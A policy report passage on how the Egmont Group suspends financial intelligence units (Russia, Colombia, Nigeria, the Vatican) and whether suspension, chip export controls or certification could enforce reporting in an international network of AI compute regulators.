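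The Heads suspended Rosfinmonitoring's membership on 18 October 2023, at an extraordinary online meeting. According to two people familiar with the discussion, the meeting lasted three hours, the Russian unit argued its case, and more than 20 other units opposed suspension. The Chair, Elżbieta Franków-Jaśkiewicz, found that their objections were unsubstantiated or had been addressed, and the suspension was adopted by consensus. It was not clear from press reports what had happened since December to justify the heavier sanction.

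Critics can reasonably call this a political decision. The stated concern was the war the Russian state had started, not a leak or a missed deadline by its FIU. An action plan could not have solved the problem because the FIU had no power to end the war. More than 20 members objected, at least one in nine. The Chair who overruled them came from Poland, one of Ukraine's closest allies. The charter's rule against obstruction mentions only a single member, so she needed a generous reading of "consensus" to overrule that many.

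On the other side, the Group requires mutual trust, a requirement now rated high risk, and it is hard to see how Ukraine's unit could have trusted Russia's. Members also feared that intelligence sent to Moscow would help the government evade sanctions or identify its opponents. These concerns seem strong enough to justify cutting off the Russian unit. They don't show that the unit had misused any intelligence, so the decision had a political cause, even if it was sensible.

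Several EU units had already stopped sharing information with Russia, which reduced the suspension's effect, though a handful had continued through the Group. The other members also lost a source. Rosfinmonitoring was receiving nearly 20 million reports of suspicious transactions a year at the time of its 2019 evaluation, and its absence may account for part of the fall in the Group's STR totals after 2022/2023. There seems to have been no public announcement of its return or of any later suspension of a member.

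### Colombia, 2024

In September 2024 Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, read out details from a confidential financial intelligence document in a televised speech. The document concerned $11 million in cash that had allegedly been flown to Israel in 2021 to pay for Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Some of the information had apparently come from Israel's financial intelligence unit, which had not agreed to its publication. The Egmont Group then cut Colombia's unit, the UIAF, off the secure network.

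The speed of the decision suggests that the Chair used the emergency power. The Group did not suspend the UIAF's membership. How and when the case ended is less clear than how it began. The sanction affected the unit's analysts, although the president had made the disclosure. Other units could still fairly ask how he had received a foreign unit's information in a form he could read on television.

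### Did suspension change anything?

| Case | Change that followed | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia, 2007–2013 | Law against terrorist financing | FATF was monitoring the country |
| Switzerland, warning in 2011 | Law allowing wider exchange | New FATF standards and foreign pressure over bank secrecy |
| Nigeria, 2017–2018 | Law separating the unit from the EFCC | Not on FATF's grey list |
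| Vatican, 2019–2020 | Agreement with the prosecutor | An evaluation by FATF's European sister body was approaching |
| Russia, from 2023 | None visible | War sanctions, and suspension from FATF |

Nigeria is the clearest case of a suspension prompting a member to change its law. The Senate debated the suspension within two weeks, and parliament passed the bill separating the financial intelligence unit from the EFCC days before the supposed deadline for expulsion. Nigeria was not on FATF's grey list then, so pressure from FATF is a weaker explanation than usual. Politicians might eventually have separated the unit anyway, but they probably wouldn't have done it that week.

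In the other cases, the Group's influence is harder to separate from that of stronger institutions. Templars' *Nigeria Exits FATF Grey List* (2025) explains that investors and the foreign banks that handle a country's international payments apply stricter checks to grey-listed countries. Bolivia's government therefore had financial reasons to change its law that had little to do with its unit's membership. The Egmont Group can only cut an agency off from the other members, which matters more to the agency than to a finance minister.

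A change in the law is also easier to show than a change in behavior. Nigeria's unit satisfied the Group in 2018, but FATF grey-listed the country in 2023. According to Templars, strengthening the NFIU was among the steps that preceded Nigeria's removal from the list in October 2025, so the unit evidently still needed work after the 2018 law. There is no public measure of whether the leaks to the Nigerian press stopped.

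The published cases may make the procedure look worse than it is. Suspensions become public more often than warnings, so a member that reforms after a warning may never appear in the public record. The published cases may also make the procedure look better than it is, because the Heads act on the complaints they receive, and a unit that depends on a powerful neighbour may not want to file one.

In the successful cases, unlike in Russia's, the government could satisfy the Group without giving up anything it valued very highly. The parliaments of Nigeria and Switzerland could amend their laws, and two Vatican offices could sign an agreement.

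### Breaches that went unpunished

In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports (the American name for STRs) that banks had filed with FinCEN. The reports covered about $2 trillion in transactions. Natalie Edwards, a FinCEN official, had already pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose such reports to a journalist, and in 2021 a court sentenced her to six months in prison.

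The Group announced no sanction against FinCEN, and there are good reasons for that. The leaked reports came mainly from banks in the United States, not from foreign units. One official had broken the law, and the American authorities prosecuted her, whereas Nigeria's unit had repeatedly failed to address the Group's concerns. But the case against Nigeria's unit also concerned details of Nigeria's own STRs, so the domestic origin of the American reports does not fully excuse FinCEN.

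FinCEN was also running the secure network at the time, so suspending the unit would have meant excluding the network's operator and losing access to reports from the world's largest financial centre. Nobody has shown that this influenced the Group, but members would have lost far more by suspending the American unit than the Nigerian one.

A unit can also misuse its powers for political ends without being publicly sanctioned. In July 2020 news emerged that Serbia's unit had asked banks for data on 20 people and 37 organisations, including journalists and human rights groups, under a law against money laundering and terrorist financing. United Nations experts criticised the request. The Egmont Group does not seem to have taken any public measure in response.

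Smaller breaches are probably common, judging by the 2016 study of EU units. Some units shared less after police and courts ignored their limits, which they could do without a complaint, a working group or a vote of the Heads. Members must also complete the census. If the 2025 survey was that census, 43 members did not complete it, and the Group has announced no sanctions against them.

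## Would suspension work among compute regulators?

Suspension would probably deter a small country in a network of compute regulators, but it would do little to the United States. Suspension deters a member when the member values the information it receives, the other members can do without the information it sends, and outside bodies add their own penalty. In the Egmont Group, that penalty usually comes from FATF. Compute regulators could meet the first two conditions for most countries, but the closest thing they have to an outside penalty is American control over advanced chips.

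### When exclusion deters

Suppose a government would gain an amount g by breaking the network's rules, for instance by passing foreign reports to its own AI companies. Let q be the chance that the other members find out and suspend it. Let v be the value of the reports it would then stop receiving, and p the cost of any outside penalty. Exclusion deters the government when

q × (v + p) > g.

The second condition acts through q, because members that depend on the offender's reports will hesitate to suspend it.

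Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations gives a rough idea of v. Suppose each developer's home country sent every other member one short notice per model.

| Home country | Notices sent | Notices received |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 7 |
| China | 4 | 29 |
| France | 2 | 31 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 32 |
| A country with no such developer | 0 | 33 |

Suppose each notice received is worth one point and breaking the rules is worth ten. If France faced a 90 per cent chance of suspension, it would expect to lose 0.9 × 31 ≈ 28 points, so it would do better to obey. The others would be much more reluctant to suspend the United States, because its notices are the ones they most want. The United States also has the least to learn from their notices, because it trains most of the models. If its chance of suspension were 10 per cent, it would expect to lose only 0.1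 × 7 = 0.7 points, and an outside penalty added to suspension would have to exceed 93 points to make obeying worthwhile.

Suspension may deter China less easily than these figures suggest, because they give every notice equal weight. Of the 29 notices China would receive, 26 would describe its main rival's models. China would badly want to keep receiving those notices, but it would also gain more by misusing them.

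Independently of this, suspension also stops further reports from reaching an agency that leaks, as it did with the Vatican's unit in 2019. It cannot recall the copies the agency already has.

### How is computing capacity divided?

The United States has most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up there. About 10 per cent went to China, including chips that China makes itself, and the remaining 18 per cent went to everyone else. The American share is rising. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they were less powerful.

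A count of known chip clusters gives similar results. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of these clusters' total computing performance and China had 15 per cent. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that uses data from Epoch and the Federal Reserve, puts the EU's share at less than 5 per cent and the combined share of all remaining countries at 5 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese totals as minimum figures because they include only verified systems.

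Ownership is even more concentrated than these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of their hardware is abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location doesn't necessarily show who uses it, because customers can rent computing from another country.

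If every country belonged to the network, suspending the United States would leave the other members with about 28 per cent of the capacity and 7 of the 33 models. Suspending China would leave them with 90 per cent of the capacity and 29 models, so by volume they could manage without China. But outsiders know little about Chinese computing, so China's own reports would be hard to replace.

Suspending even a small member could deprive the network of important information. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their computing power by renting it abroad. Three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold roughly 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. Suspending Malaysia would therefore hide much of what Chinese developers do outside China, whereas the network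 might lose only a handful of reports by suspending Norway.

### What would a large country gain by joining?

The American government would gain more than seven notices. It no longer collects reports on large training runs, so the European Commission could tell it what American companies are training. Reports from Malaysian providers could show which Chinese firms rent American chips, which American officials badly want to know. But if the network did not permit members to use reports for export control, those officials would have to promise not to use them for the purpose that interested them most. They could also get much of this information without joining, by reviving the survey that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

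China would see American training schedules, but it would have to describe hardware that it has good reason to hide. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. A Chinese provider that reported its chips honestly might therefore be admitting to a breach of American law, and it could lose its supplier if a foreign regulator shared the report with Washington.

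For both governments, then, the benefits of joining depend on uses of the reports that the other would never accept.

### What stands behind the Egmont Group

The Egmont Group relies on rules set by another body, FATF, which requires every country to outlaw money laundering and terrorist financing. As a result, two units that exchange a report have roughly the same offence in mind. The Egmont Group lists the laundering requirement first in its table of risks and calls it "the cornerstone" of a solid system.

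FATF's assessors also do much of the inspecting, so the Egmont Group can open a case based on their grades. Outside the Group, the penalty for a country on a FATF list is stricter checks by foreign banks. Private banks impose many of these checks themselves, so the governments that made the list don't have to organise them.

Compute regulators have no such base. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared the rules of the EU and of countries outside the two AI superpowers. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define which models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use numerical thresholds, and theirs differ by a factor of ten. In most of these jurisdictions, an official could not say whether the rules covered a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because the rules don't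 mention size.

The study did find that almost every jurisdiction addresses the same four functions in similar terms and borrows from the same few international texts. This overlap might help diplomats write a common standard, but an assessor could not yet use it to grade a jurisdiction.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues propose that states found an International AI Organization, based partly on FATF and partly on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping. The organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, as meeting international standards of oversight.

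Certified countries would penalise uncertified ones by banning imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI, and they could also stop selling them specialised chips. Under the proposal, certification could require both bans. A country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would then risk losing its own certificate. This addresses a weakness of the Egmont Group, where members lose nothing by being lenient.

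Certification raises both q and p. If Malaysia's regulator stopped reporting the large clusters in Johor, the organisation could withdraw Malaysia's certificate. Data centers there would then lose their supply of new chips, the country's exporters would lose customers, and other governments would have to comply with the withdrawal to protect their own trade.

A ban on goods with AI in their supply chains would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't see whether an engineer used AI to design a car part. The ban would either catch almost everything or depend on paperwork that exporters could falsify. Countries that imposed it would have to defend it under world trade rules, which limit discrimination between trading partners but allow exceptions for security. The scheme also requires governments to agree on minimum standards. Trager and his colleagues say it could work as governments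 come to agree on the risks.

It would also struggle with the United States, as FATF does. FATF's assessors gave the country a failing grade in 2016 for its rules on who owns companies, but FATF never put it on either list. Japan and Germany seem very unlikely to refuse American goods because Washington had stopped sending reports on training runs.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, the countries that would be hardest to suspend. Under the proposal, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, members would limit the size of training runs and stop research towards superintelligence. They would also track AI chips and check how the chips' owners use them, because Scher and his colleagues assume that the parties don't trust each other. Together, the two leaders could put heavy pressure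 on any third country. The draft offers much less for handling a dispute between the two, and they would both have to halt the work in which they compete most fiercely. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

### Chips as the penalty

The United States already withholds chips as a penalty, though not for failing to report. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to rented computing. The department's export-control bureau said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

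The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives such a company more than a set amount of computing. Linked data centers are counted together, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by splitting its work among them. If a data center's operator doesn't disclose enough about who owns its customers, the supplier must resolve the ownership question before shipping.

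The limit equals the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, which is small. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed in the earlier example, 750 of them would need

10^25 ÷ (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or a little over a year, to pass the EU's threshold for a single model.

The rule also resembles a FATF list. It names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and requires licences for advanced chips sent there, unless the buyer is American and the exporter reports the shipments. The bureau can add countries to the list. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could restrict imports or blacklist foreign companies in response. One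 government drew up this list, while FATF's members decide theirs together after an evaluation.

Pressure of this kind may already be producing reports. In the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures would be closer to a compute provider's report than what most current laws require. A network could build on this if its chip-exporting members agreed to treat any country that withheld reports as a diversion risk. The value of p would then be very large for Malaysia.

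How much the penalty hurts depends on how much rented computing it stops. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters make up about a third of the computing Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models. In its model, each additional tenth of China's rented computing that the rule stops delays the growth of this training capacity by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented computing. China could not easily make up the loss at home, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

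The rule won't cover some of the rented computing. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social network. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The rule also excludes data centers inside the United States for now, so a Chinese firm could rent computing in Virginia. Smuggling is another way around the rule. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI found that gap by comparing the two countries' records, and compute regulators could check each other's reports in the same way.

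Threatening to cut off chips would not work on China, because it has already lost legal access to the best American ones. A network could only offer to restore that access, which would require Washington to supply a rival in exchange for information. Washington shows little sign of wanting to do this. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips, a more powerful Nvidia model, for data centers in Southeast Asia, and the export-control bureau returned the applications without acting on them.

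The legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules. The bureau also backed a bill in Congress that would have given it wider authority. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both facts. ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce it.

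Withholding chips as a penalty would also bring export control back into the network, which this report argued against earlier. The risk is smaller if members withhold chips only to punish a refusal to report, and never act on what an honest report reveals. Malaysian officials would have to believe that the Americans could keep to that distinction. Only one member could impose the penalty, and it could threaten all the others without ever facing the same penalty.

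Denying companies access to a market differs from suspension because it can work even when their government won't cooperate. If the United States withheld its reports, the European Commission could still enforce the AI Act against American developers that sell in Europe, without France or Ireland having to agree to a suspension. But the Commission could not use this power on a developer that never sold there, and the United States might retaliate with tariffs on European exports.

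### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have begun to arrange something much more limited than a network. Their earlier attempts went badly. Four people who attended when an American delegation went to Switzerland for talks on AI in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as a theoretical worry and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". In November 2024 the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

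After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, both governments promised a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next exchange would take place by November. Washington calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

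Few details had emerged by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed the public statements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that each government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. He also wanted to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems, which China's public summary did not include. Neither side had announced who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or on what date the talks would take place.

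By then the two countries also disagreed about the rule on rented chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days after the rule's release, the two presidents met in Shenzhen, where Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, though the presidents expected to meet again in December.

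The planned US-China AI incident channel would serve a different purpose from a network of compute regulators. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Training has usually ended long before such incidents, so neither government would learn of a run in progress from an alert. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

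In a channel with two members, neither can suspend the other, but either can stop answering. That threat may be enough to keep up warnings about accidents, because each government wants to hear quickly about an incident that could spread to its own systems, and has to send warnings if it expects to receive them. It would be a weak safeguard for training-run reports, because a government that hid a run would lose nothing unless the other side found out. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

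### A small club or a wide network?

A club of allies could exchange full reports with less fear that a rival would read them. If its members were the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, they would account for 28 of Epoch's 33 models and between 75 and 85 per cent of the known cluster performance in 2025. They already cooperate on security, and several control exports of chipmaking equipment, so they might also agree on a common penalty for outsiders.

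Suspension would be even less useful against the United States in such a club, because the United States would hold nearly all of the members' computing capacity. If it were suspended, the other members would have less than a tenth of the world total and would depend on whatever American companies filed in Brussels. The members would also get no information about the sites in Johor, so if a developer split a run between Malaysia and two member countries, they would learn about only part of it.

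A wide network could include Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and China if members exchanged very little, perhaps only the owner, size and dates of each run. Exchanging less could weaken suspension because an excluded member would lose less, but members would also have less information to misuse. Suppose China valued the notices it received at 29 points, could gain 20 by misusing them, and faced a 50 per cent chance of suspension. Its expected loss would be 14.5 points, less than the gain, so it would break the rules. If the notices contained a quarter as much, the expected loss would fall to 3.6 points and the gain to 5, and China would still break the rules.

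With an outside penalty of ten points, the expected loss under full notices is 0.5 × (29 + 10) = 19.5, just short of the gain of 20. Under thin notices it is 0.5 × (7.25 + 10) ≈ 8.6, well above the gain of 5. Because the penalty stays the same while the gain shrinks, a wide network that exchanges thin notices could be easier to police than one that exchanges full notices, as long as somebody outside the network is willing to impose the penalty.

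Since nobody has arranged such a penalty, the club is the more realistic place to start. It could attract others with rewards, which are easier to arrange than punishments because they don't require every member to agree to hurt a partner. The November 2026 rule already drops the licence requirement for American buyers in the five named countries when exporters report their shipments. If the United States offered the same relief to any Malaysian data center that filed training-run reports with a Malaysian regulator, Malaysia would have a strong commercial reason to join and to avoid being suspended later.

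Rewards of this kind would work on countries that need American chips, but not on the United States itself. If a future administration stopped sending reports, the remaining members could stop sharing theirs with the United States to protect their own companies' information, and then ask American developers directly about any model they wanted to sell in Europe.
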